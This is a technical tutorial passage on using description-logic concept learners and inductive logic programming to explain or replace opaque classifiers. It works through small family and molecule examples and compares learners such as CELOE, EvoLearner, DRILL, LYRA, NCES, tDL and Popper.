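# Auditing learned classifiers with description-logic rules: how checkable, how accurate and how faithful they are

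## Logical definitions, concept learners and what an audit asks of them

Concept learning in description logic is a branch of machine learning that produces written definitions. A concept learner takes background knowledge and positive and negative examples of a category, and searches for a formula, such as "person with at least one daughter", that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. Inductive logic programming (ILP) does the same with if-then clauses. The first description logics date from the mid-1980s, and Stephen Muggleton founded ILP as a field in 1991.

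Researchers have recently turned to logical definitions and concept learners as a remedy for opaque models. In *LYRA*, Abdulmaqsod, Mahmood and colleagues start from graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph by repeatedly combining information from their neighbours. Chemists use these networks to look for drug candidates, but the reasons behind a prediction are largely hidden from them. A logical definition, by contrast, gives its reasons explicitly. An auditor who must decide whether to trust a network could replace it with a definition, or could fit a definition to the network's answers and treat it as a description of the network. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the other.

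### A small knowledge base

Description logics are formal languages that define classes of things by their types and their relations to other things. *A Description Logic Primer* (Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks, 2012) introduces them with family relationships, and six people are enough to show the main features. The vocabulary has names for individuals, classes (Female, Male, Parent) and two-place relations, called roles (parentOf).

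| Individual | Recorded class | Recorded children |
|---|---|---|
| Julia | Female | Anna, John |
| John | Male | Clara |
| Anna | Female | |
| Clara | Female | |
| Peter | Male | Harry |
| Harry | Male | |

Two general statements complete the knowledge base. Parent ≡ ∃parentOf.⊤ defines a parent as anyone who is the parent of at least one thing, where ⊤ is the class of everything. Female ⊓ Male ⊑ ⊥ means that nothing is both female and male, where ⊥ is the empty class. A reasoner is a program that derives logical consequences. From these statements and the facts, it can derive that Julia is a parent, even though nobody recorded it.

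Class expressions are formulas that pick out sets of individuals. Many papers call them concepts.

| Constructor | Example | Meaning | Members that follow from the knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | Female ⊓ Parent | mothers | Julia |
| or | Male ⊔ Parent | males and parents | Julia, John, Peter, Harry |
| not | ¬Female | anything not female | John, Peter, Harry |
| some | ∃parentOf.Female | has a daughter | Julia, John |
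| only | ∀parentOf.Female | has no child who is not female | none |
| at least n | ≥2 parentOf.⊤ | has two or more children | Julia |

The word "only" misleads people. Krötzsch and colleagues warn that ∀parentOf.Female also includes anyone without children, since they have no child who is not female. To require a child as well, one writes (∃parentOf.⊤) ⊓ (∀parentOf.Female). The row is still empty, even for John, because the knowledge base does not rule out unrecorded children.

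Counting can also go wrong, because in description logic two names can refer to the same individual unless something rules that out. Julia's children, Anna and John, provably count as two only because Anna is female, John is male and nothing is both. If both were girls, someone would have to state explicitly that they are different people.

An interpretation gives class expressions their exact meaning. It consists of a set of things Δ, a subset of Δ for each class name, a set of ordered pairs for each role, and one element of Δ for each individual name. C ⊓ D denotes the intersection of two subsets, C ⊔ D their union, and ¬C the remainder of Δ. An R-partner of x is any y such that the pair (x, y) is in R. ∃R.C denotes the set of all x with at least one R-partner in C; ∀R.C denotes the set of all x whose R-partners are all in C; ≥n R.C denotes the set of all x with at least n R-partners in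 C. A model of a knowledge base K is an interpretation that makes every statement in K true. K entails H(a), written K ⊨ H(a), if a belongs to H in every model of K.

The name of each logic indicates its constructors. EL has "and", "some" and ⊤. ALC adds "or", "not" and "only", and ALCQ adds "at least n" and "at most n". A suffix (D), as in the ALCQ(D) of *LYRA*, adds comparisons with data values, so a definition can mention a number above some threshold. Reasoning in more expressive logics can take longer. Standard reasoning in EL takes polynomial time at worst, while the algorithms for ALC can take exponential time. The constructors appear under other names in OWL, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard language for ontologies (formal vocabularies with general statements about their terms), so ordinary OWL software can load a learned definition.

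### The learning problem

Abdulmaqsod and colleagues state the task in its usual form. Given a knowledge base K and two sets of individuals with no member in common, E⁺ and E⁻, find a class expression H such that

K ⊨ H(p) for every p in E⁺, and K ⊭ H(n) for every n in E⁻.

Suppose an archivist marks Julia and John as positive and the other four people as negative. Female misses John and wrongly covers Anna and Clara. Parent covers both positives but also Peter. Two formulas fit perfectly: ∃parentOf.Female, which covers anyone with a daughter, and Parent ⊓ (Female ⊔ ∃parentOf.Female), which covers all mothers and any father with a daughter. They agree on all six people but disagree on any woman who has only sons, so a perfect fit doesn't establish which category the archivist had in mind.

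Learners commonly limit overfitting by preferring short formulas. *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC* (2025) studies the problem of deciding whether any expression of size at most k fits the examples, partly because a shorter expression may be a more transparent explanation. Restricting the logic also helps. Some richer logics have a constructor that names a single individual, so {julia} ⊔ {john} could fit the examples perfectly but be useless for classifying anyone new. EL, ALC and ALCQ have no such constructor.

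Often no expression fits real data exactly. *Semantics-Aware Caching for Concept Learning* (2026) notes that learners then look for the expression with the best accuracy, precision, recall or F1 score, and that most do so with a heuristic search that refines candidates step by step.

### When facts are missing

The condition on negatives requires only that K not entail H(n), which is much weaker than requiring K to entail ¬H(n).

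Baader and Nutt, in a handbook chapter on basic description logics, explain the open-world assumption with an example about Peter and his child Harry. If a database lists Harry as Peter's child and lists no one else, then Harry is Peter's only child, because under the closed-world assumption whatever the records do not contain is false. A description-logic knowledge base K works on the open-world assumption, so the same entry means only that Harry is one of Peter's children. Peter has a daughter in some models of K and none in others, so K entails neither that he has a daughter nor that he lacks one. If K also states that Harry is male and that Peter has at most one child, the reasoner can prove that Peter has no daughter.

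A definition can thus have three outcomes for an individual: provably in, provably out, or undetermined. A yes-or-no classifier that answers yes when K entails H(a) merges the last two into "no". That does little harm when the records are complete, as they may be for a molecule with every atom and bond on file, but a good deal in a general-purpose knowledge base. DBpedia, which is extracted from Wikipedia, lacks 68% of the information on places of birth, according to Abdulmaqsod and colleagues. A definition that required a birthplace in Europe would reject many Europeans in DBpedia because their records are incomplete, even if the definition itself were correct.

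The choice of assumption can greatly change a definition's membership. ∀parentOf.Female has no provable members in the family on the open-world reading, but it has four on the closed-world reading: John, whose one recorded child is a girl, and the childless Anna, Clara and Harry. The definition in *LYRA* uses entailment, while *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC* defines fit as truth in an interpretation that comes with the example. That interpretation is fully specified, so anything that is not true in it is false.

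Entailment can also hold when no single record accounts for it. In an example that Baader and Nutt take from Greek myth, Iokaste has two children, Oedipus and Polyneikes. Polyneikes is also the child of Oedipus, and has a child, Thersandros. The knowledge base lists Oedipus as a patricide and Thersandros as not one, and has no entry either way for Polyneikes. Does Iokaste have a child who is a patricide and who in turn has a child who is not? If Polyneikes is a patricide, he is such a child, because his child Thersandros is not a patricide. If Polyneikes is not a patricide, Oedipus is such a child, because Polyneikes is his child. The answer is yes in every model, although the child differs from model to model. Someone who checked the formula by looking for one matching person in the knowledge base could easily answer no.

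### The same definition as a clause

In ILP the daughter definition is a clause:

`hasDaughter(X) :- parentOf(X, Y), female(Y).`

X has a daughter if X is the parent of some Y and Y is female. The part before `:-` is the head, the part after it is the body, the comma means "and", and capital letters are variables. Grosof, Horrocks and colleagues (2003), in *Description Logic Programs*, give the translation constructor by constructor. A class name C becomes C(x); "and" stays "and"; ∃P.C becomes P(x, y) and C(y), where y is a new variable; and "or" splits the clause into two clauses with the same head. Background facts also translate directly. *Learning Description Logic Ontologies. Five Approaches. Where Do They Stand?* (2021) shows one example in both settings, turning the facts of an ILP problem into the assertions of a description-logic problem.

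The learning problem also has the same form. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) defines it as finding a set of clauses that, together with the background knowledge, entails every positive example and no negative one. In the paper's toy example, Alice is happy and Bob, Claire and Dave are not. Alice and Bob are lego builders, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and Alice and Claire enjoy lego. Of six candidate clauses, only `happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A)` fits, which in description logic is LegoBuilder ⊓ EnjoysLego. The background knowledge does not have to state that Bob does not enjoy lego, because ILP usually makes the closed-world assumption.

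The notations come apart on harder definitions. Grosof and colleagues give the example of a "home worker", someone who lives and works at the same location. As a clause this is easy:

`homeWorker(X) :- work(X, Y), live(X, Z), loc(Y, W), loc(Z, W).`

Two chains start at X and meet again at W. A class expression built from the constructors above can't express this, because each "some" or "only" opens a new branch and nothing can make two branches end at the same unnamed thing. Clauses can also use relations among three or more things, while description logics normally allow only two, and clauses can refer to themselves. For example, Cropper and Dumančić define the last element of a list as the last element of the list's tail, or the head if the tail is empty.

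Description logic can express some things that plain clauses (those with a single positive head and no negation) cannot. One is that every person has a father, known or unknown, because a plain clause cannot assert the existence of someone without a name. Another is that every person is a man or a woman, which would require an "or" in the head. Plain clauses also cannot express negation, counting, or "only" in the body of a definition.

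ILP systems partly make up for this with negation as failure, which treats an atom as false if no proof of it exists. Grosof and colleagues read this "not" as "not believed" rather than "false". Adding a fact never removes a conclusion in description logic, but it can under negation as failure. In an example from Cropper and Dumančić, a person is happy if it is sunny and not a weekday, and the conclusion that they are happy disappears once somebody adds that today is a weekday. So if a learned class expression gives a "yes" on a half-documented case, that answer still holds when the remaining documents arrive, whereas a "yes" from a clause that contains "not" may turn into a "no".

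### Replacing a model and describing it

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish two approaches to understanding a classifier. One is to use a model that people can inspect directly, such as a short rule list. The other is to keep the opaque model and explain it afterwards, for example with a surrogate, which is a readable model fitted to the opaque model's predictions. They warn that such after-the-fact explanations can be misleading or unstable and are open to manipulation.

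The same concept learner can serve either purpose, depending on the examples it is given. If E⁺ contains the cases that truly belong to the category, the learned expression is a candidate replacement, which an ontology engineer may want to add to an ontology as the definition of a class. If E⁺ contains the cases that the network assigns to the category, rightly or wrongly, the expression is a surrogate.

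Vidal and Ferry point to what the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect, in which several models perform almost equally well on a task while relying on different features. Because this happens on many tasks, a replacement that matches the network's accuracy has not necessarily found what the network found. *LYRA* mixes the goals of replacing a network and describing it. Its introduction presents the opacity of graph neural networks as the problem, but its experiments compare the system with three other concept learners on eight datasets and include no graph neural network, so the scores are relevant only to replacement.

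### The measures, on ten cases

A hypothetical example has ten molecules, a network that predicts toxicity, and two definitions. The nitro rule, ∃hasPart.Nitro, was learned from the true labels. The chlorine rule, ∃hasAtom.Chlorine, was learned from the network's predictions. A "yes" means toxic.

| Case | True label | Network | Nitro rule | Chlorine rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
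| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 6 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | no |
| 9 | no | no | no | no |
| 10 | no | no | no | no |

Predictive accuracy is the share of cases in which a model gives the true label. The network is wrong on cases 5 and 6, so its accuracy is 80%. The nitro rule is also 80% accurate, with errors on cases 4 and 7. The chlorine rule is wrong on cases 4, 5 and 6, so its accuracy is 70%.

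Fidelity is the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same answer as the model it describes. The chlorine rule differs from the network only on case 4, so its fidelity is 90%. The nitro rule differs from the network on cases 4, 5, 6 and 7, so its fidelity as a description of the network would be 60%.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of a rule's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the actual positives that the rule finds. Against the true labels, the chlorine rule has a precision of 3/4, a recall of 3/5 and an F1 of 0.67. F1 can also be computed with the network's answers in place of the true labels, which gives the chlorine rule a precision of 1, a recall of 4/5 and an F1 of 0.89. A reported F1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two the rule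 was scored against.

| | Accuracy | Fidelity | F1 against labels | F1 against network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro rule | 80% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Chlorine rule | 70% | 90% | 0.67 | 0.89 |

F1 does not count correct "no" answers, so rules that answer "yes" too often can still score well. The empty definition ⊤, which classifies every molecule as toxic, has precision 1/2 and recall 1, so its F1 against the labels is also 0.67, although its accuracy is only 50%.

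A rule's fidelity to the network and the network's accuracy together limit how accurate the rule can be. With yes-or-no answers, a rule is wrong when it agrees with the network's mistake or differs from its correct answer. If the network errs on 20% of cases and the rule differs from it on 10%, the rule's error rate must lie between 10% and 30%. The chlorine rule's error rate is 30%. Similarly, two models that are each 80% accurate can agree on anywhere from 60% to 100% of cases, and the nitro rule and the network agree on 60%.

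Soundness and completeness are stricter than fidelity because they concern every possible input, not just a sample. A rule is sound if the network also predicts every conclusion the rule yields. A set of rules is complete if it derives everything the network predicts. Case 5 shows that the nitro rule is unsound, and case 4 shows that the chlorine rule is incomplete. It is unknown whether the chlorine rule is sound. None of these ten molecules is a counterexample, but no number of agreeing cases can prove the rule sound, and a proof has to work from the network's weights. The ILP literature uses "complete" in another sense. Cropper and Dumančić call a hypothesis complete if it entails all the positive examples, which depends on a finite list and not on a network.

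### What an auditor wants from a rule

An auditor first wants to learn whether the network relies on a feature it should ignore. If chemists are confident that chlorine has nothing to do with this kind of toxicity, a chlorine rule with 90% fidelity is a reason for alarm, but not yet proof. The network may respond to something else that accompanies chlorine in these molecules. The Rashomon effect also applies to surrogates as much as to the models they describe, so another formula may match the network's outputs equally well and mention different atoms. To test whether the network relies on chlorine, the auditor can run it on molecules that contain chlorine without the features that usually accompany it, and on molecules that have those features without chlorine.

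Auditors also want to predict the network's answers. For that, a rule's wording matters less than its fidelity on cases that were not used to fit it and that come from the population the network will face. Soundness would make some predictions certain. If the chlorine rule were sound, auditors would know without running the network that it would call any chlorinated molecule "toxic". If the rule set were complete, they would also know that the network would answer "no" wherever no rule applied.

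Vidal and Ferry count error detection among the benefits of transparent models, and quote Cynthia Rudin and colleagues' remark that "understandable models have understandable flaws". An auditor can also look for the network's errors by querying the difference between two definitions written in the same language. The expression ∃hasAtom.Chlorine ⊓ ¬∃hasPart.Nitro picks out molecules that the surrogate marks as toxic and the reference definition does not. In the table it returns case 6, and the reverse difference returns cases 5 and 7. The chemist then checks these three molecules, two of which are the network's only mistakes. The query depends on complete records, because on the open-world reading a molecule with an unlisted part can never be proved free of nitro groups. It also depends on the quality of the reference definition. If the nitro rule, the surrogate and the network all misclassify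 a molecule in the same way, the query does not return it.

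## How concept learners build a definition from examples

Even with one class name and one role, a knowledge base allows infinitely many class expressions, because ∃parentOf can nest to any depth. A learner can test only a small fraction of them, so its results depend heavily on which candidates it tries and in what order. The archivist's problem is small enough to follow by hand, with Julia and John as positive examples and Anna, Clara, Peter and Harry as negative ones.

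### Refinement search

Refinement search starts from ⊤, the class of everything, and makes it more specific in small steps. Lehmann and Hitzler (2009), in *Concept learning in description logics using refinement operators*, worked out the theory and built the method into DL-Learner, an open-source program that calls this search OCEL. The steps come from a refinement operator, a function that maps each expression to a set of more specific ones:

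- ⊤ turns into a class name, a negated class name, ∃r.⊤, ∀r.⊤, or an "or" of several of these.
- A class name turns into one of its direct subclasses.
- ∃r.C and ∀r.C change when the operator refines the C inside them or puts a narrower role in place of r.
- Any expression can gain a further condition through "and".

Specialising an expression never adds members, so it can remove a wrongly covered negative but can't recover a missed positive. OCEL therefore drops any expression that misses too many positives, along with everything the operator could have made from it. The user sets this limit through a tolerance called noise. At zero noise, OCEL drops any expression that misses even one positive.

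OCEL scores the surviving candidates, by default, as

score = accuracy + 0.5 × (gain in accuracy over the parent expression) − 0.02 × n.

Here n is how far the search has already expanded the candidate. The search takes the candidate with the highest score, adds its refinements of length n + 1, and raises its n by one. New candidates start with the n their parent had before this increase. Length counts names, quantifiers and connectives, so ∃parentOf.Female has length 3.

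DL-Learner lets users exclude names from the vocabulary. Without the name Parent and at zero noise, the archivist's problem runs as follows.

1. ⊤ covers all six people, so its accuracy is 2/6, or 33%.
2. At length 1 the operator produces Female, which misses John, and Male, which misses Julia. The search drops both. At length 2 it drops ¬Male and ¬Female for the same reasons.
3. At length 3 it produces ∃parentOf.⊤, which covers Julia, John and Peter. The accuracy is 83%, the gain is 50 points and n is 2, so the score is 0.83 + 0.25 − 0.04 = 1.04. Female ⊔ Male also has length 3 but covers everyone, and scores only 0.29.
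4. The search expands ∃parentOf.⊤. Putting Male in place of ⊤ loses John. Putting Female there gives ∃parentOf.Female, which covers Julia and John and nobody else, and the search stops.

Lehmann and Hitzler wanted a refinement operator with four properties. An operator is complete if it can reach every more specific expression, up to equivalence, and proper if it never returns an expression equivalent to its input. It is finite if it returns finitely many refinements, and non-redundant if it never reaches the same expression by two routes. They proved that no operator for ALC or several richer logics can be complete, proper and finite at once, and that, under a mild assumption, no complete operator can be non-redundant. They chose a complete and proper operator and handled the other two problems in the search. The search deals with infinitely many refinements by expanding by one length at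 a time. It also checks an ordered list of earlier expressions to catch duplicates such as Female ⊓ Parent and Parent ⊓ Female, which typically takes about 1% of the running time.

The penalty on n also lowers a candidate's score each time it is expanded, so the search cannot stay with one promising candidate forever. Lehmann and Hitzler could therefore prove that if some ALC expression fits the examples, the search eventually finds one that does, though the proof sets no time limit. In their tests on predicting which chemicals cause cancer, a noise setting of 40% gave definitions of about 5 symbols in under a second. At 28%, the search took 53 minutes on average and gave definitions of about 30 symbols, with slightly better test accuracy. The search also fills up memory because it stores every candidate. DL-Learner can optionally limit expansion to the 20 most promising candidates every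 300 seconds, but this may discard the path to the best answer.

CELOE adapts OCEL for people who edit ontologies and expect suggestions at once. Demir and Ngonga Ngomo, in *Neuro-Symbolic Class Expression Learning*, give its score for moving from an expression s to a refinement s′ as

φ(s, s′) = Q(s′) + λ(Q(s′) − Q(s)) − β|s′|,

where Q is a quality measure such as F1, |s′| is the length of s′, and λ and β are weights. CELOE thus penalises length directly. According to *Class expression learning for ontology engineering*, this strong bias makes it almost certain to find any suitable short expression and less likely to produce long ones. Most of the running time goes into the scores, because each one requires a reasoner to work out which individuals belong to the expression, and a search may need thousands.

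### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary learners keep a population of expressions, change them at random and favour the better ones. If the starting population is poor, most of this search can be wasted. Lehmann and Hitzler ran a standard genetic programming algorithm with 500 expressions over 50 generations. On a classic puzzle about telling two groups of trains apart, it took 33 seconds, while refinement search took less than one. The genetic algorithm often returned a short definition because it could not find a longer, more accurate one.

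*EvoLearner* (Heindorf, Blübaum and colleagues, 2022) improved how the search starts. It takes biased random walks through the recorded facts, beginning at positive examples, and translates each walk into a class expression. A walk from Julia to Anna and on to Anna's class would give ∃parentOf.Female. Walks from John could give Male ⊓ ∃parentOf.Female. Each such expression is true of at least one positive example, whereas a randomly assembled formula may be true of nobody.

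EvoLearner stores each expression as a tree, with connectives and quantifiers at the branching points and names at the tips. Mutation replaces part of a tree, such as changing ∃parentOf.Male to ∃parentOf.Female. Crossover swaps parts of two trees. For example, Male ⊓ ∃parentOf.Female and Female ⊓ ∃parentOf.Male could exchange their first halves to become Female ⊓ ∃parentOf.Female and Male ⊓ ∃parentOf.Male. Selection then favours the expressions that separate the examples best, and the cycle repeats.

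These changes can widen an expression as well as narrow it, so a candidate that misses John can still develop into the right answer. OCEL would prune that candidate. However, evolutionary search lacks OCEL's guarantee, and two runs with different random numbers may return different definitions. Heindorf and colleagues removed components one at a time and traced EvoLearner's advantage to its random walks and its treatment of numerical data.

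### Reinforcement learning

CELOE scores each refinement by its immediate result, without considering the refinements that could follow. Suppose the positive examples are people who have a sister, and everyone in the data has at least one sibling. Refining ⊤ to ∃hasSibling.⊤ lowers the score because it adds length without improving accuracy, even though the next refinement, ∃hasSibling.Female, is the correct definition. Demir and Ngonga Ngomo call such scores myopic and blame them for much of the time wasted in refinement search.

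Their learner DRILL keeps the refinement steps but trains a neural network to estimate the long-run value of each step. In reinforcement learning, the value to maximise is the discounted return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next, and γ a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 5 that lies two steps ahead still counts for 4.05. The reward for a step is CELOE's own score, or a fixed maximum if the new expression reaches an F1 of 1. CELOE by itself corresponds to γ = 0.

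DRILL's network uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to individuals based on their recorded relations. DRILL averages the embeddings of four groups: the members of the current expression, the members of the proposed refinement, the positives and the negatives. Its training data doesn't need to be labeled by hand, because the program generates random expressions of up to five symbols and treats the members of each as positives and all other individuals as negatives. It then trims the larger group until the two are the same size. Early in training it chooses refinements at random, and later it follows its own estimates.

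Demir and Ngonga Ngomo found that DRILL reached its goal at least 2.7 times faster than earlier refinement learners on 390 problems. But DRILL must still retrieve the members of every candidate it considers. Averaging also loses information, because two different groups can have the same average.

LYRA (2026) replaces the fixed refinement steps with two neural agents. It takes its first expression from a random one-step walk starting at a positive example, and the agents then build on it. At each step they can add a class, a role with its quantifier, or a data value, or they can stop. Each agent uses Dempster–Shafer theory to distribute belief over sets of options, so it can put weight on "Molecule or Bond" without choosing between them. LYRA combines the two agents' beliefs by taking each pair of sets, one from each agent, multiplying their weights and assigning the product to their intersection.

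Abdulmaqsod and colleagues give an example with the four options Molecule, Atom, Bond and Ring. The first agent assigns a belief of 0.7 to {Molecule} and 0.3 to {Molecule, Bond}. The second assigns 0.6 to {Atom, Molecule, Bond} and 0.4 to the set of all four. Both of the second agent's sets contain Molecule and Bond, so the overlaps are the first agent's sets. The combined belief is therefore 0.7 for {Molecule} and 0.3 for {Molecule, Bond}, and LYRA adds Molecule to the expression. When two sets don't overlap, the combination rule discards the product of their beliefs and rescales the rest.

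After each step the agents share the reward

R = F1 + 1/L,

where L is the length of the expression. The second term is very large for short expressions. In the ten-molecule example, the empty definition ⊤ has an F1 of 0.67 and a length of 1, so it would earn 1.67. The much more useful ∃hasPart.Nitro, with an F1 of 0.80 and a length of 3, would earn only 1.13. The agents collect a reward at every step, which gives them a reason to keep going, and LYRA's published definitions do average between three and eight symbols on seven of its eight datasets. But the formula itself does not rank definitions the way most users would.

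Abdulmaqsod and colleagues describe LYRA's computation as linear in the size of the vocabulary and independent of the size of the knowledge base. That is plausible for choosing the next piece of an expression, but computing the F1 score in the reward still requires determining which examples the expression covers, which takes time on a large knowledge base.

### Neural synthesis

*Neural Class Expression Synthesis* (Kouagou and Demir, 2023) treats concept learning as translation from sets of examples into class expressions. Its method, NCES, does no search when given a new problem. A neural network takes the embeddings of the positive and negative examples and outputs a table of scores, with one row for each symbol and one column for each position in the output. The symbols are the class names, role names, connectives, quantifiers, punctuation and a marker for empty positions. NCES picks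 the highest-scoring symbol for each of up to 32 positions and cuts the string at the first empty one.

To make training data, Kouagou and Demir generate thousands of expressions from a knowledge base, remove any that have a shorter equivalent, and compute the members of each. They then train the network to recover each expression from a sample of members and non-members. In one test, the hidden definition was Iodine ⊔ (∃inBond.(Carbon-17 ⊔ Fluorine)). One version of NCES reproduced it exactly, and another returned Fluorine-92 in place of Fluorine but still classified every example correctly. CELOE ran out of time having reached only ¬Hydrogen, with an F1 below 4%.

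Training took 46 minutes for one version of the network on this chemical knowledge base. Afterwards it answered in a fraction of a second, while CELOE needed more than three minutes per problem. Kouagou and Demir estimate that, with training time included, the network becomes faster overall than CELOE after about 13 problems and faster than EvoLearner after about 69. Every new knowledge base requires new training, so an auditor with a single question would save no time. NCES also did worse on the smallest knowledge base they tested, which had 724 individuals and gave the network less to learn from. The translation step does not compare its output with the examples, so it does not catch poor answers.

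Kouagou, Heindorf and colleagues also point out in *ROCES* that ontology engineers label only a few individuals at a time, while synthesis networks train mostly on large sets of examples and perform poorly on small ones. Ideally, a learner would find the smallest subset of examples for which every fitting expression also fits all the others. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, an exact search for that subset could take about 10⁶⁰ checks, so ROCES approximates it by varying the number of examples during training, favouring small samples. If a training expression has 40 positives and the smallest sample is 10, ROCES draws 10, 20, 30 or 40 of them with probabilities of 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. It samples the negatives in the same way.

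### A decision tree over neighbours

A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. In *Tree-Based OWL Class Expression Learner over Large Graphs*, Demir, Yekini and colleagues (2025) use class expressions as the tests. Their learner, tDL, reads the facts recorded about each example, turns them into candidate expressions, fits an ordinary decision tree, and converts the tree into a definition.

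The records contain three facts about Julia: she is female, she is a parent of Anna, and she is a parent of John. tDL makes three kinds of expression from such facts.

- A class membership gives the class itself, here Female.
- A relation to an individual gives expressions that name the individual, such as ∃parentOf.{anna} and ∀parentOf.{anna}.
- The neighbour's class gives more general versions, such as ∃parentOf.Female and ∀parentOf.Female.

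Julia's facts yield nine expressions, and the facts about all six people yield 14 distinct ones. Each expression becomes a column in a table, with a 1 for each person it holds for and a 0 for everyone else. Four of the columns are enough to show the next step.

| Person | Female | Male | ∃parentOf.Female | ∃parentOf.Male | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julia | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | positive |
| John | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | positive |
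| Anna | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | negative |
| Clara | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | negative |
| Peter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | negative |
| Harry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | negative |

The tree algorithm looks for the question that makes the resulting groups purest. One measure of impurity is entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of positives in a group. Entropy is 1 when positives and negatives are equally common and 0 when only one kind is present. The entropy of the six people starts at 0.92. Asking about Female leaves the average entropy at 0.92, because one person in three is positive in each group. Asking about ∃parentOf.Male lowers it to 0.87. Asking about ∃parentOf.Female lowers it to 0, so the algorithm stops and returns ∃parentOf.Female as the definition.

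Harder categories need several tests. Demir and colleagues illustrate this with the "Aunt" problem from a benchmark about families, whose knowledge base already has classes such as Father, Mother and Brother. Positives and negatives are equally common, so the entropy at the root is 1. The definition has three branches, which imply that the tree tests, in order, whether a person is female, has a sibling who is a father, is married to a brother, and has a sibling who is a mother.

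| Female | ∃hasSibling.Father | ∃married.Brother | ∃hasSibling.Mother | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | not asked | not asked | aunt |
| yes | no | yes | not asked | aunt |
| yes | no | no | yes | aunt |

To turn a path into logic, tDL joins its questions with "and" and puts ¬ in front of every question with the answer "no". The three paths become:

1. Female ⊓ ∃hasSibling.Father
2. Female ⊓ ¬∃hasSibling.Father ⊓ ∃married.Brother
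3. Female ⊓ ¬∃hasSibling.Father ⊓ ¬∃married.Brother ⊓ ∃hasSibling.Mother

The full definition joins the three branches with "or". The second branch is too broad, since it doesn't require the husband's siblings to have children, but it fits the benchmark's examples.

By Lehmann and Hitzler's measure the definition has 32 symbols, and many are unnecessary. "A, or B without A" means the same as "A or B", so the negations can go:

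Female ⊓ (∃hasSibling.Father ⊔ ∃married.Brother ⊔ ∃hasSibling.Mother).

This version has 13 symbols and the same members. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that tDL's definitions can grow quite long compared with those of other learners. The Aunt case suggests that some of the extra length comes from how the tree is written out, and a simplification step could remove it.

The negations also make it misleading to check the branches one at a time. For example, a woman may be married to a brother while her own siblings are only partly on record. On the open-world reading, a reasoner can't prove that she has no sibling who is a father, so it can't prove that she belongs to the second branch. It can still prove that she meets the whole definition, because in every model she either has such a sibling and falls under the first branch, or has none and falls under the second.

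tDL looks up each example's neighbourhood once and never has to score a candidate against the whole knowledge base. On a version of DBpedia with 1.1 billion facts, it returned definitions in 62 to 71 seconds, while OCEL, CELOE, EvoLearner and DRILL all ran out of memory. The three problems were tiny, however. The first asked for any expression that covers Barack Obama and excludes Angela Merkel, and the largest had four politicians. The computer also mattered. Demir and colleagues used a machine with 64 GB of memory. On a server with about 500 GB, Abdulmaqsod and colleagues did get a definition from DRILL on a DBpedia version with more than 850 million axioms, although CELOE and EvoLearner still stopped with errors.

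The weakness of tDL is that its tree can test only the expressions it has already extracted. The basic version covers only one step from each example, so it can use information about a grandchild only if a class such as Grandmother already records the connection. Demir and colleagues describe how to extend the expressions to further steps. They also suggest refining the most useful expressions and fitting the tree again, but warn that refinement could lead to overfitting. Either change would enlarge the table.

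### Learning clauses

ILP systems face the same choice of where to look, but most build their answer one clause at a time. FOIL, which J. Ross Quinlan published in 1990, starts with a clause that covers everything and adds conditions until it covers no negative. It then removes the positives that the clause covers and begins another clause for the rest. On the aunt problem, it might first find

`aunt(X) :- female(X), hasSibling(X, Y), father(Y).`

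and then look for a second clause to cover the remaining aunts. A decision tree does something similar when it sends everyone who fails one question on to the next.

FOIL chooses conditions by their gain, t × (log₂ q₁ − log₂ q₀), where q₀ and q₁ are the shares of positives among the ways of satisfying the clause before and after adding a condition, and t is the number of earlier positive cases that still satisfy the clause. In the archivist's problem, two of six people are positive, so q₀ is 1/3. Adding `female(X)` leaves one positive among three people, so the gain is 0. Adding `parentOf(X, Y)` leaves four parent–child pairs, three of which have a positive parent. The gain is 2 × (log₂ 3/4 − log₂ 1/3) = 2.34, so FOIL adds this condition. Adding `female(Y)` then removes the last negative.

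Like CELOE, FOIL can overlook a condition that helps only in combination with a later one. Lehmann and Hitzler see a further risk in building a definition clause by clause, because an early clause may be a poor choice for the whole. DL-Learner treats every candidate as a complete definition, which often gives shorter results but takes more time and memory.

Aleph, Ashwin Srinivasan's widely used ILP system, limits the search by starting from a single positive example. It first builds the bottom clause, the most specific clause that covers the example within limits set by the user. For John this could be

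`hasDaughter(X) :- male(X), parentOf(X, Y), female(Y).`

Any useful generalisation of this clause keeps some conditions and drops others, so there are only eight combinations to consider. Dropping `male(X)` gives the right definition. Aleph then removes the positive examples that the chosen clause covers and takes a new example. But a molecule with dozens of atoms and bonds can have a very long bottom clause, and the number of combinations doubles with every condition. Users restrict the bottom clause with mode declarations, which state what kinds of arguments each relation takes. DL-Learner gets much the same information from the knowledge base, since ontologies usually record facts such as that `hasChild` applies to people.

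Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel's Popper (2021) uses each failed program to rule out others without testing them. A solver proposes a complete program, and Popper tests it on the examples. `hasDaughter(X) :- female(X)` misses John, a positive example, so Popper rules out all more specific programs, which would miss him too. It also covers Anna, a negative example, so Popper rules out all more general programs, which would cover her too. `hasDaughter(X) :- parentOf(X, Y)` covers Peter, another negative example, but misses no positive ones, so Popper can still try more specific versions. Adding `female(Y)` gives a correct program.

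OCEL's pruning uses the first half of this reasoning. Popper uses both halves and tests smaller programs first, so its first solution is the smallest in the language it searches. But the original version of Popper requires an exact fit, so a single wrong label can make it reject the right program.

### Numbers and missing facts

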